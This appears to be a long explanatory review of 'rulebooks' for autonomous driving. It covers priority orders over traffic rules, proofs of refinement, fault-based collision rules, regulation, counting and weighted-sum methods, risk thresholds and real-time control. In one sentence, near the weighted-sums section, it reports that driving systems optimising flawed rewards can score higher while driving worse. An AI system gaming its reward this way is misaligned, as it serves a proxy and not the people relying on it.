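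The same thing happens with real data. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote scoring functions for 19 driving rules and compared the resulting rankings with human judgements of pairs of trajectories. Their rule about keeping to the correct side of the road normally checks the car's whole outline. Checking only its centre point changed the ranking for 69 pairs, although the order of the rules stayed the same. In 171 cases, a different rule settled the comparison. Agreement with human judgements fell only from 81% to 79%, so many of the changed rankings must have been about as defensible as the old ones.

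Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A car with this rule tries to avoid hitting anyone, and if it can't, it brakes as hard as possible, because a slower impact has a lower score.

### From ranked rules to ranked outcomes

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority preorder, so one rule may outrank another, tie with it, or be incomparable to it. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using the turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable surface and respecting lane direction have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable.

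For rules, r′ ≻ r means that r′ takes priority over r. The rulebook then ranks outcomes as follows:

x ≽ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ≻ r with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, x is at least as good as y if every rule on which x does worse is outranked by a rule on which x does better. (The original paper writes the outcome relation the other way round, with the better outcome on the smaller side of the sign.)

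Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is always a preorder. The important property is transitivity. Without it, a car could prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and have no best choice. To prove transitivity, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, but x does worse than z on some rule r. Take r and all the rules above it, and keep only those on which the three outcomes don't all score the same. Since the rulebook is finite, at least one of the remaining rules, m, has none of the others above it. On m, x can't do worse than y, because x would then have to do better than y on a higher rule, and all three outcomes score the same on every rule above m. For the same reason, y can't do worse than z on m. Since the three scores on m aren't all the same, x does better than z on m. So m isn't r and must outrank it, as the definition requires.

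They also prove that two outcomes tie only if they have the same score on every rule. If two rules have equal rank, a gain on one can't make up for a loss on the other, so two manoeuvres that each break a different one are incomparable, not tied. Before the car can treat them as equally good, the designers have to decide how much of one violation is equivalent to a given amount of the other.

Two familiar methods are special cases of rulebooks. If the rules have a total order, the car compares outcomes lexicographically, by the highest-priority rule on which they differ. If all the rules have equal rank and the designers combine the rules' scores in a weighted sum, the result is the single cost function that many planners use.

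When scores are graded, a lexicographic order can put a tiny gain on a higher rule ahead of a large loss on a lower one. Suppose clearance outranks travel time, and the car should keep 1.5 metres from a parked lorry but can manage only about a metre. A gap of 100 cm then ranks above one of 99 cm, even if the extra centimetre adds ten minutes to the trip. At 1.5 metres or more, every outcome has a clearance violation of zero, so travel time decides. Designers therefore have to set the threshold for full compliance carefully, since the lower rules have little influence until the car reaches it.

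### An obstacle in the lane

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. Trajectory *a* ends at the obstacle. Trajectory *b* squeezes past within the lane. Trajectories *c* and *d* both cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, but *d* takes a longer route.

Each one gets a score on four rules. Three are yes-or-no rules, to keep the example simple. The fourth is path length, where 1 means the shortest because only the order matters.

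| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The first rulebook puts blockage at the top and path length at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are both in between, and neither ranks above the other:

- blockage ≻ lane keeping ≻ path length
- blockage ≻ clearance ≻ path length

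Trajectory *b* does worse than *a* only on path length. It does better on blockage, which outranks path length, so *b* ≻ *a*. Trajectory *c* does worse than *a* on lane keeping and path length but better on blockage, which outranks both, so *c* ≻ *a*. The same reasoning gives *d* ≻ *a*. Trajectories *c* and *d* differ only on path length, where *c* does better, so *c* ≻ *d*.

Trajectories *b* and *c* are incomparable. Trajectory *b* does worse on clearance, and the only rule above clearance is blockage, on which the two score the same, so *b* isn't at least as good as *c*. Trajectory *c* does worse on lane keeping, and only blockage is above that rule too, so *c* isn't at least as good as *b*. Trajectories *b* and *d* are also incomparable.

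The designers can settle the matter by ranking the two middle rules one way or the other:

| Pair | Lane keeping and clearance incomparable | Lane keeping ≻ clearance | Clearance ≻ lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | *b* ≻ *a* | *b* ≻ *a* | *b* ≻ *a* |
| *a*, *c* | *c* ≻ *a* | *c* ≻ *a* | *c* ≻ *a* |
| *a*, *d* | *d* ≻ *a* | *d* ≻ *a* | *d* ≻ *a* |
| *c*, *d* | *c* ≻ *d* | *c* ≻ *d* | *c* ≻ *d* |
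| *b*, *c* | Incomparable | *b* ≻ *c* | *c* ≻ *b* |
| *b*, *d* | Incomparable | *b* ≻ *d* | *d* ≻ *b* |
| Best choice | *b* or *c* | *b* | *c* |

With lane keeping first, the full order is *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *d* ≻ *a*, and the car squeezes past. With clearance first, it is *c* ≻ *d* ≻ *b* ≻ *a*, and the car crosses the line. The incomplete rulebook already ruled out *a* and *d*, so the designers only had to decide whether lane keeping or clearance should rank higher.

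Censi and colleagues ran both complete versions on the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a parked vehicle as the obstacle. They replaced the yes-or-no clearance rule with a graded one, which scores how far the gap falls short of the required distance. As expected, the planned path stayed within the lane and passed too close to the parked vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first.

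"Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" treats unranked pairs of rules as an advantage, because a specification should leave engineers free to decide the details its writers don't care about. This works if the writers left a pair unranked because they didn't care about the order. If they left it unranked because they couldn't agree, the engineers will quietly decide something the writers thought was important. The rulebook looks the same in both cases. At nuTonomy, developers ranked the remaining pairs until they had a total order, which the planner used.

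### Three safe changes

Nobody writes a complete rulebook in one go, so designers need to know which changes will leave their earlier decisions intact. Censi and colleagues allow three:

1. Add a priority between two rules that were incomparable.
2. Merge rules of equal rank into a single rule.
3. Add a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that each of these changes refines the ranking of outcomes, meaning that if x ≻ y before the change, then x ≻ y after it. The changes may rank pairs that used to be incomparable, and adding a rule may also break ties.

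The obstacle example shows the first change. The four strict preferences in the first column of the table above also appear in the other two columns. This is true in general because adding a priority removes none of the old ones, so if a higher rule made up for each of x's losses before, it still does.

When two rules are merged, the new score has to rise whenever either of the old ones does. A weighted sum with positive weights satisfies this. Suppose the designers had given lane keeping and clearance equal rank and then merged them. With equal weights, *b*, *c* and *d* all score 1 on the merged rule, so *b* wins on path length. If clearance counts double, *b* scores 2 while *c* and *d* score 1, and *c* wins. Both mergers are permitted, so the choice of weights still matters. The theorem guarantees only that no choice of positive weights will upset a preference that already existed.

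Some natural ways of merging rules do not preserve the original rulebook's preferences. For rules of equal priority, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares the largest violation scores. Suppose two outcomes both score 3 on one rule, and on the other rule the first scores 1 and the second scores 2. The first is strictly better under the original rulebook, since it does better on one rule and worse on none. But both have a maximum of 3, so merging the rules removes this preference, and a lower-priority rule may reverse it.

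The third change preserves existing preferences because the new rule ranks below the old ones. If x ≻ y, then x already does better than y on at least one old rule, so x is still preferred however badly it does on the new rule. If two outcomes used to tie, the new rule may put one ahead of the other.

### A value discovered late

Adding a rule anywhere else carries no such guarantee. Censi and colleagues call it a potentially destructive operation and go through the possibilities in an appendix. A rule at the top overrides everything below it. A rule in the middle can reverse any preference that rested on the rules beneath it. Even a rule that is incomparable with an existing one can remove a clear preference.

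Suppose that the designers of the earlier robotaxi had forgotten about ambulances and ranked only C ≻ L ≻ T (hitting nobody, lane markings, punctuality). When an ambulance comes up behind, the car can stay in its lane or cross the solid line to make room. Assume that neither choice endangers anybody or affects the arrival time. Staying in the lane is then strictly better, because only L distinguishes the two. After some complaints, the designers add E, let emergency vehicles through:

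| Where they put E | Stay in lane or make room? |
|---|---|
| At the bottom, C ≻ L ≻ T ≻ E | Stay in lane |
| Between C and T, incomparable with L | Incomparable |
| Above L, C ≻ E ≻ L ≻ T | Make room |

The theorem covers E only at the bottom of the ranking, where E is nearly useless because it matters only when choosing between outcomes that are equally good in every other respect, including punctuality. If the designers discover an important value late, they can't rank it where it belongs and keep the guarantee.

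This isn't really a flaw in the mathematics, because the designers want to reverse the old, mistaken preference, and no theorem could both preserve and correct it. But a manufacturer that has tested its cars and argued their safety on the basis of the old ranking can no longer assume that those results hold.

It may not have to start from nothing, though. The ranking of two outcomes depends only on the rules where their scores differ, so a new rule can't reverse the order of two outcomes that score the same on it. E scores zero whenever no emergency vehicle is near, so the designers could concentrate on situations that involve one. A new rule about smooth braking would narrow the work much less, because it affects almost every drive.

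The restriction also makes rulebooks harder to reuse. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook that each region extends with local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. If the international rulebook already has a passenger comfort rule, adding the local rule at the bottom would rank driving on the correct side of the road below comfort, which is absurd. So either the shared part has to be very short, with only rules that should outrank every local one, or it has to include a general rule such as "drive on the correct side", and the vehicle has to look up the side for each country.

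This would probably come up often. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019, for driving in a limited area. The team estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups. In their sketch of such a hierarchy, comfort and progress are at the bottom. Most of the 185 or so missing rules would presumably rank above them, where the theorem doesn't guarantee that existing preferences are preserved.

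### A collision the car cannot avoid

The most controversial rulebook in the paper ranks collisions by blame. Suppose a car is about to hit something in its own lane and can avoid it only by swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues split the rule against collisions into one rule that scores collisions for which the car would be at fault and another that scores collisions caused by somebody else. The first rule outranks the second, so the car stays in its lane.

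They tested this by giving their planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead. Both were moving towards the car at 1 m/s, one in the opposite lane and one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (about 34 km/h), and the team limited its braking to 3.5 m/s². At that rate it needs nearly 13 metres to stop, so it had to hit one of them. The team scored a collision by the car's expected speed on impact.

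When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane. Swerving gave the car more distance to brake, so the impact was slower. When avoiding at-fault collisions had priority, the planner kept to its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. The car was not at fault in this collision, but the impact was harder by the experiment's measure.

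Goodall had objected to this kind of reasoning five years earlier, in reply to people who thought automated cars needed no ethics because they would rarely be responsible for a crash. He argued that being free of liability isn't the same as behaving ethically, and that a car should also protect people who are at fault. Someone who has drifted into the wrong lane because of a heart attack or a moment's inattention can be hurt as badly as anyone else.

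Strict priority makes the objection stronger. Under this rulebook, any at-fault collision is worse than any collision that somebody else causes. The car would accept a head-on crash at 60 km/h caused by another driver to avoid scraping a blameless driver's door at walking pace. It is hard to believe that anyone, even the manufacturer, would want that.

A car that always minimises damage, however, will sometimes steer into people who did nothing wrong because hitting them does less damage. Goodall himself rejects pure damage minimisation for this reason. Given a choice of two vehicles to hit, such a car would pick the one with the better safety rating, penalising that vehicle's owner for buying a safe car. The driver in the opposite lane in nuTonomy's experiment could make a similar complaint.

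People seem to give some weight to who caused a problem. In one scene that Chang and colleagues studied, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default rulebook favoured evasive manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, to restore the required distance. Most of the human judges preferred the car to hold its course, and Chang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians, not the car, having closed the gap. But nobody was about to get hurt, so the scene supports taking responsibility into account for clearance but gives little evidence on whether it should outweigh the severity of a crash.

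A scoring function can also make fault look more settled than it is. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* mentions that human drivers may be able to plead necessity, a defence that excuses breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. A court might therefore not blame a driver whose swerve prevented a much worse crash. If so, a rule that counts every collision after a swerve as the car's fault, regardless of the harm prevented, would be legally as well as ethically wrong.

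The formalism also lets designers rank harm to people, whoever caused the crash, above fault. But graded harm scores almost never tie exactly, so fault would rarely affect the choice. Designers could avoid this by treating small differences in expected harm as equal, for instance by sorting crashes into a few bands of severity. Fault would then determine the choice between two crashes in the same band, but could never justify choosing a fatal crash over a scrape. This seems better than either of the rulebooks in the experiment, though somebody would still have to choose the bands.

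### Who should set the priorities

Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and regard all other priorities between groups of rules as open to discussion. They want the important ones, especially those on safety and liability, to come from national or global regulations that follow an informed public debate, rather than from engineers. Manufacturers would share this high-level rulebook and fill in the rest themselves. The three safe changes suit this arrangement because a company that makes only those changes can't overturn a strict preference set by the regulator.

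Wongpiromsarn, one of the original authors, still has this division of labour in mind. A regulator could use its rulebook to judge a car's behaviour after the fact, when the other road users' actions are known, and a designer could then extend the same rulebook to plan under uncertainty. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) continues this work on planning, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) aims to make such planning fast enough for a moving car, with a catalogue of 25 rules.

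Lawmakers have started to write a few priorities into law. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require a vehicle to give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it can't avoid putting somebody's life at risk, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. In a rulebook, the first requirement fixes the top of the ranking. The ban on weighing people means the scoring function must give the same score whoever the victim is. The last requirement forbids ranking a rule that protects passengers above one that protects people outside the vehicle.

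Germany's government proposed similar priorities a year earlier, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The bill also put human life first and ruled out weighting by personal characteristics, but it went further on traffic law. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it had to put itself into a minimal risk condition and suggest possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who could approve one. A car in front of Lin's fallen branch would therefore have had to stop and wait for a supervisor's approval. In the obstacle example, by contrast, getting past the blockage outranks keeping to the lane. This difference illustrates why Censi and colleagues wanted a public decision.

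Neither text mentions fault in its provisions on unavoidable harm. Both vehicles in nuTonomy's experiment could have people in them, so putting human life first doesn't settle which one to hit. Being on the wrong side of the road is probably not a "personal characteristic". A manufacturer could plausibly defend either of the planner's choices under these rules, which would leave the choice to its engineers.

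A public debate might not produce a single order. Chang and colleagues sorted their 19 rules into ranked groups, with the rules most critical to safety at the top, followed by those on keeping to the road and the correct side of it. In a dataset of 92 traffic scenes, this ranking agreed with the majority of human judges on about 81% of the comparisons. The typical judge agreed with the majority only slightly more often, about 84% of the time.

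When they let the order of the groups vary from scene to scene, with the most safety-critical group always first, agreement rose to 86%. They take this as evidence that the right order depends on context. The increase probably exaggerates the effect, since they chose each scene's order to fit the same judgements they used to measure agreement. Their practical examples are more convincing. An ambulance on an emergency call may put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. A regulator who wanted to cover such cases would have to specify each order and the conditions in which it applies.

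## Choosing an action when the ranking is incomplete or the outcome uncertain

A ranking can leave two rules unranked relative to each other, but a car in traffic still has to act. For example, the robotaxi's incomplete ranking is C ≻ E ≻ T and C ≻ L ≻ T, where C is hitting nobody, E is letting emergency vehicles through, L is obeying the lane markings and T is arriving on time. When an ambulance comes up behind, the car has two options, neither of which endangers anyone. It can make room by crossing a solid line onto an empty shoulder, which will make it late, or it can stay in its lane and arrive on time.

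In a rulebook these two options are incomparable, because making room does worse on L, staying does worse on E, and neither rule outranks the other. The planner needs some further method for choosing:

- Under strict priority, the designers put all the rules in a single order, and the highest rule on which the options differ decides.
- Under counting, the car counts the satisfied rules in each rank and compares the counts from the top rank down.
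- With a weighted sum, every violation has a price, and the car takes the option with the lowest total.

| Method | What the designers have to add | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | E ≻ L or L ≻ E | Makes room under E ≻ L, stays under L ≻ E |
| Counting | Nothing | Stays |
| Weighted sum | A weight for each rule | Makes room if E weighs more than L and T together |

Counting requires no further input from the designers, but it makes the ambulance wait so that the taxi can be punctual, even though the designers ranked E above T.

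### Counting satisfied properties

Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out the theory behind counting. They objected that a rulebook with unranked pairs doesn't determine what a car will do. Their method uses yes-or-no properties, such as safety or comfort, and a car must be able to satisfy each one without automatically satisfying another. They assume the car has an "oracle" that predicts which properties each possible action would satisfy.

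The designers supply a partial order of the properties. An evaluator then gives every set of properties a value on a single scale, and the car takes the action whose set has the highest value. Phan-Minh and colleagues call an evaluator consistent if it meets five conditions:

1. Satisfying at least one property is better than satisfying none.
2. If each set contains a property of the same value, striking out both leaves the comparison unchanged.
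3. If no property in one set has the same value as a property in the other, the set with the single most valuable property wins, however many properties the other set has.
4. If the designers ranked one property above another, it has the higher value.
5. Two unranked properties have the same value unless the rest of the ranking gives a reason to separate them.

Stated exactly, the last condition is that for q to have a higher value than a property p that is not ranked against q, some property with q's value must rank above p, and some property with p's value must rank below q.

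Phan-Minh and colleagues prove that a partial order has a consistent evaluator exactly when designers can sort its properties into N ranks so that every priority runs from a higher rank to a lower one and every property lies on a chain of priorities through all N ranks. Given such ranks, counting the satisfied properties in each and comparing the counts like the digits of a number meets all five conditions. Conversely, given a consistent evaluator, designers can form the ranks by grouping properties of equal value. Condition 4 ensures that two properties linked by a priority fall in different ranks. Condition 5 guarantees each property a neighbour in the ranks just above and below it, and linking these neighbours forms the chain.

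They also prove that the ranks are unique. If two sortings gave a property different ranks, joining the longer chain below it to the longer chain above it would produce a chain of more than N properties. Two of those properties would then have to share a rank, which is impossible because one has priority over the other. All consistent evaluators therefore order the sets in the same way, and the designers have nothing to tune after they specify the properties and the partial order.

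The robotaxi's ranks are C at the top, E and L in the middle, and T at the bottom. E and L have the same value, so condition 2 lets them cancel out, and the choice depends on punctuality. Counting therefore treats E and L as tied when they are incomparable, which the designers never agreed to.

In a larger example in the paper, safety is at the top of the ranking, avoiding deadlock (getting stuck) is in the middle, and fuel efficiency, comfort and courtesy are at the bottom. A sixth property, lawfulness, doesn't affect the comparison because neither of the two actions is lawful.

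| Action | Properties satisfied | Counts, top rank first |
|---|---|---|
| α | Safety, no deadlock, fuel efficiency | [1,1,1] |
| β | Safety, comfort, courtesy | [1,0,2] |

Both actions satisfy three properties. They tie in the top rank and α leads 1 to 0 in the middle rank, so α wins regardless of the counts in the bottom rank.

If every rank holds a single property, counting is the same as strict priority. Phan-Minh and colleagues give the order safety ≻ no deadlock ≻ lawfulness. Under this order, a stuck car may break the law to get moving if it can do so safely, so it would drive around the fallen branch in Lin's example.

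Counting also never reverses a strict preference in the partial ranking. Suppose a rulebook with the same yes-or-no rules gives x ≻ y. In the highest rank where the two differ, x can't fail a rule that y satisfies, because x would then have to do better on some higher rule, and they don't differ on any. So x has the higher count in that rank and wins.

### An order that counting cannot handle

Suppose the designers began with C ≻ L ≻ T, then added E after complaints but could agree only that C ≻ E, leaving E unranked against both L and T. This order has no consistent evaluator.

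Under Condition 5, E must have the same value as L. If E's value were higher, some property with L's value would have to rank below E, but nothing ranks below E. If it were lower, some property with L's value would have to rank above E, but only C does, and C is worth more than L. By the same reasoning, E must have the same value as T. But L and T can't have the same value, because L ≻ T. In terms of the theorem, E lies only on the chain C ≻ E, which is one property too short. Phan-Minh and colleagues make the same kind of argument about a small abstract order.

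They suggest repairing such an order by adding comparisons. Here, either E ≻ T or L ≻ E would do, but the two can lead to different decisions. Suppose the car can let the ambulance pass by waiting at a junction, but would then arrive late. It waits under E ≻ T. Under L ≻ E, E and T share the bottom rank, so the two options tie. The designers therefore have to decide which comparison to add, a question they had left open, before the car can count anything.

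### One value or two?

Counts also depend on how the designers divide their values into properties. Suppose they replace E with two properties, one for leaving an emergency vehicle room to pass and one for not slowing it down. The two are separate enough to meet the paper's requirement, because a car may make room only after the ambulance has had to brake, or may speed ahead of the ambulance without making room.

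In the original case, making room satisfies both new properties and staying satisfies neither. Somebody who cares about lane discipline could then replace L with "don't cross solid lines" and "keep off the shoulder":

| Properties in the middle rank | Make room | Stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, L | [1,1,0] | [1,1,1] | Stay |
| E in two parts, L | [1,2,0] | [1,1,1] | Make room |
| E in two parts, L in two parts | [1,2,0] | [1,2,1] | Stay |

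The car's behaviour reverses twice from the first row to the last, although the designers have only described the same values in more detail. A regulator could prevent this by fixing both the list of properties and their order, but then anyone who wanted a value to count for more would argue for splitting it up. The uniqueness theorem doesn't help, because it applies only once the list is fixed.

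Yes-or-no properties cause a further problem when every option is bad. If a car must hit someone either at 50 km/h while staying in its lane or at 5 km/h while crossing a line, both options fail on safety. If lawfulness ranks next and nothing else separates the options, the count favours the faster collision. Graded scores avoid this, but they leave no yes-or-no results to count.

### Strict priority and its thresholds

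Strict priority is less affected by splitting a rule. If the designers replace E with two rules next to each other in the order, the higher one decides between making room and staying, just as E did. Strict priority is also consistent with the incomplete ranking it completes. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* relies on a proof that every rulebook can be refined into a total order, and that an option that is best under the refinement is also unbeaten under the original. Strict priority remains popular with researchers, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a recent planner that uses it.

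When rules are strictly ranked, a tiny gain on the top rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it, so a plan that adds a centimetre of clearance beats one that arrives ten minutes sooner. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. The chance of hitting somebody is never quite zero and hardly ever exactly equal for two plans, so a rule that minimises it would settle almost every choice before rules about lanes, comfort and punctuality had any effect. Designers can reorder whole groups of rules to suit the situation, as Chang and colleagues do, but the smallest gain in the top group would still outweigh any loss in the others.

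Wongpiromsarn deals with this by giving each rule a threshold. Any risk at or below the threshold counts as zero, and the choice then depends on the lower rules. Suppose the threshold is a collision chance of 1 in 1,000. The car no longer crawls past every pedestrian, but it treats a chance of 0.9 in 1,000 as zero and would accept it for a slightly smoother ride. Just above the threshold, the collision rule again overrides the lower ones, and the car would accept any delay to reduce the chance from 1.1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

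Thresholds also create ties. Wongpiromsarn proves that if at least one plan meets every threshold, the optimal plans are exactly those that meet them all. With loose thresholds, many plans could qualify, and the planner would again have to choose among plans that the ranking doesn't separate.

Ignoring small differences between plans, instead of setting a fixed threshold, can make the ranking circular. Suppose the car should leave 150 cm beside a parked lorry and ignores differences of less than 10 cm. Three plans leave gaps of 116, 108 and 100 cm, and the narrower the gap, the quicker the trip. The car ranks 108 above 116 because it is quicker, and 100 above 108 for the same reason. But it ranks 116 above 100, because a difference of 16 cm is too large to ignore. A fixed threshold avoids this because each plan gets a single score on each rule.

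Designers can also merge several rules into one, so that a small gain on one no longer overrides a large loss on another. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* merges two comfort rules, one on acceleration and one on path curvature, by adding their scores. But someone has to set the weights, so the merged rule has the same problems as other weighted sums.

The paper merges the gaps in front of and behind the car by taking the larger shortfall, and describes the result as a refinement. But like the 2021 method that compares the largest violations, this can discard strict preferences. If the front gap has the larger shortfall, the planner might leave the rear gap short even if it could widen that gap without making anything else worse.

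### Weighted sums

Weights let a large loss on a minor rule outweigh a small gain on a major one, which is often what people want. They also account for how bad each violation is and require the car to solve only one optimisation problem.

With yes-or-no rules, weights can reproduce strict priority exactly. If T weighs 1, L 2, E 4 and C 8, each rule outweighs all lower rules combined, so the car chooses as it would under C ≻ E ≻ L ≻ T. With graded scores this can fail, because a large enough violation of a minor rule can outweigh a violation of a major one, whatever the fixed weights. Operations researchers have studied which weights are equivalent to a strict order, and *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) draws on that work for vehicle control.

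The main drawback is that a change to one weight can alter behaviour that seems to have nothing to do with it. Suppose a lorry blocks part of the lane. The car pays 10 points per metre of missing clearance, 1 point per second over the line, and some number of points per second of delay:

| Option | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Delay | Total at 0.1 per second of delay | Total at 0.2 | Total at 0.6 |
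|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.5 m | 0 s | 0 s | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 4 s | 2 s | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Wait for the lorry | 0 m | 0 s | 40 s | 4.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |

When the penalty for delay is 0.1 points per second, the car waits. At 0.2 it crosses the line, and at 0.6 it squeezes past with half a metre too little room. The engineers changed only the delay penalty, so a reviewer who searched their edits for changes to the safety settings would find none. To discover the effect, somebody would have to rerun the situations in which the weights might change what the car does, but nobody has a list of those situations.

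This example is made up, but reviews of real objective functions give similar warnings. Many driving systems learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which usually combines several goals. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined 19 publications on such rewards and judged that 13 of them used rewards for behaviour that is only correlated with good driving. A system that strongly optimises such a reward can score higher while driving much worse. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that there are no robust measures for evaluating a particular reward function, and extends its criticism to the objective functions of conventional planners.

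### When the outcome is uncertain

In the examples so far, the car mostly knew what would follow from each option. A real planner rarely does. Wongpiromsarn's paper of March 2026 therefore gives each rule r a risk measure ρ as well as a threshold γ. The risk measure turns the whole range of scores that a plan x might receive into one number. The plan's score on the rule is then

max(ρ(r(x)) − γ, 0).

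The planner compares these scores the same way as ordinary rulebook scores, so the result is still a preorder. The risk measure can be the expected score or the worst possible score. It can also be the "value at risk", a level that the score stays at or below with a chosen probability, or the "conditional value at risk", which is roughly the average over the worst few per cent of cases.

Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Some pedestrians take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so the car's actions change the risk. She assumes a 0.1% chance that somebody steps out whatever the car does, a further 0.9% chance if it slows down at all, and a further 1% if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². Under the collision rule, a collision's score is the square of the impact speed.

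| Plan | Chance that somebody steps out | Collision score if they do | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop, at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with keeping the same speed, gentle braking makes a collision milder but ten times as likely. Its expected score is therefore much worse, but its worst possible score is better.

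The rulebook puts avoiding collisions first, then lane keeping, with traffic flow and comfort unranked at the bottom. Without changing this order, the designers can make any of the four plans the best:

- If they accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going.
- If they accept no chance that high and tolerate less than 1 metre of deviation from the lane, it brakes to a stop.
- If they accept no chance that high but tolerate a full metre of deviation, it moves over.
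- If they use the worst score with a threshold of at least 175 but below 225, and tolerate less than 1 metre of deviation, it slows gently.

So a regulator who fixed only the order of the rules would leave the car's behaviour here almost entirely open. The risk measures and thresholds matter just as much, and they seem harder to debate in public than whether safety should come before comfort.

The probabilities are invented, and a real planner would have to estimate very small probabilities from limited data. Moving over also looks harmless only because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn took the idea from an incident in Romania, where a Tesla steered around someone who had fallen in front of it and hit an oncoming car.

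### Searching for the best plan

A car has infinitely many plans to choose from. The algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, published in September 2026, searches them one rule at a time. It divides the space of plans into boxes and calculates the risk of the plan at the centre of each. It assumes a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar plans, which gives upper and lower bounds on the risk throughout the box. It then discards boxes that can't contain the best plan for the top rule, divides the others further, and carries the surviving plans down to the next rule. If time runs out, it returns the best plan found so far and, for each rule, a bound on how much better the score could have been among the plans left by the higher rules.

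In the main test, a simulated car merges between two vehicles on a motorway. The rules, in descending priority, are to avoid collisions, avoid making the vehicle behind brake hard, keep a three-second gap, and drive comfortably. For the first three, the risk is the average over the worst 5% or 10% of 200 simulated cases, in which the other drivers may react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The starting plan exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 m/s² and had a discomfort score of 0.6. Within 22 milliseconds, the algorithm found a plan that met the first three thresholds and reduced the discomfort score to 0.40.

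The 22-millisecond timing excludes the most computationally demanding part, the algorithm's requests for about 370 risk evaluations per run. According to the paper, a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice, but the guaranteed bounds don't yet cover the network's errors or the error from using only 200 cases. The limit on how quickly risk can change is also an estimate, based on random pairs of plans plus a safety margin.

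Much can also depend on the thresholds in this test, not only on how the rules are ranked. The top rule, on collisions, measures how far two vehicles overlap and allows an average overlap of 1.5 cm over the worst 5% of cases. With 200 cases, the worst 5% is ten, so a plan could drive 15 cm into another vehicle in one of them and still satisfy the rule if the other nine had no overlap. The rule about three-second gaps likewise allows an average shortfall of two seconds over the worst 10% of cases.

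### Approximating priorities in real time

Solving a separate optimisation problem for every rule may take too long in a moving car. The controller in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, from the lorry automation company TORC Robotics, solves a single problem for each plan. It plans the next three seconds, ten times a second. It sorts the rules into tiers for safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. At every step of the plan, each tier has one number that covers its worst violation. The controller squares these numbers, multiplies them by 10⁸, 10⁵, 10² and 1 respectively, and looks for a plan with a low total.

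These weights heavily favour the higher tiers but don't give them strict priority. Coming 3 cm too close to the edge of the road incurs about the same penalty as driving 1 m/s over the speed limit. Squaring also makes the penalty for very small violations almost zero, even in the safety tier. The paper acknowledges both points and explains that squared penalties made the calculation more reliable.

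The median calculation took 28 milliseconds on a workstation. A few took far longer, up to 5.74 seconds, so the team set a limit of 90 milliseconds, after which the controller uses the best plan it has found so far. The slowest calculation then took 104 milliseconds, and about 12% reached the limit. Some of these unfinished plans were physically impossible, in one case by more than 15 metres. The controller therefore runs the chosen steering and acceleration through a model of the vehicle to work out where the car will really go.

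The team tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. On 16 safety and traffic rules it achieved 93.6% compliance, against 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and about 92% for two simpler controllers. Separating the tiers helped, because the gap to the human driver grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points when the team gave all four tiers a weight of 10⁴. Making every rule stricter by raising all the weights to 10⁸ widened the gap to 1.03 points.

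The average of 93.6% hides changes in individual rules that don't follow the priorities:

| Rule | Tier | Compliance compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Keep off surfaces that cars can't cross | Safety | −2.9 points |
| Stay on the drivable surface | Safety | −2.1 points |
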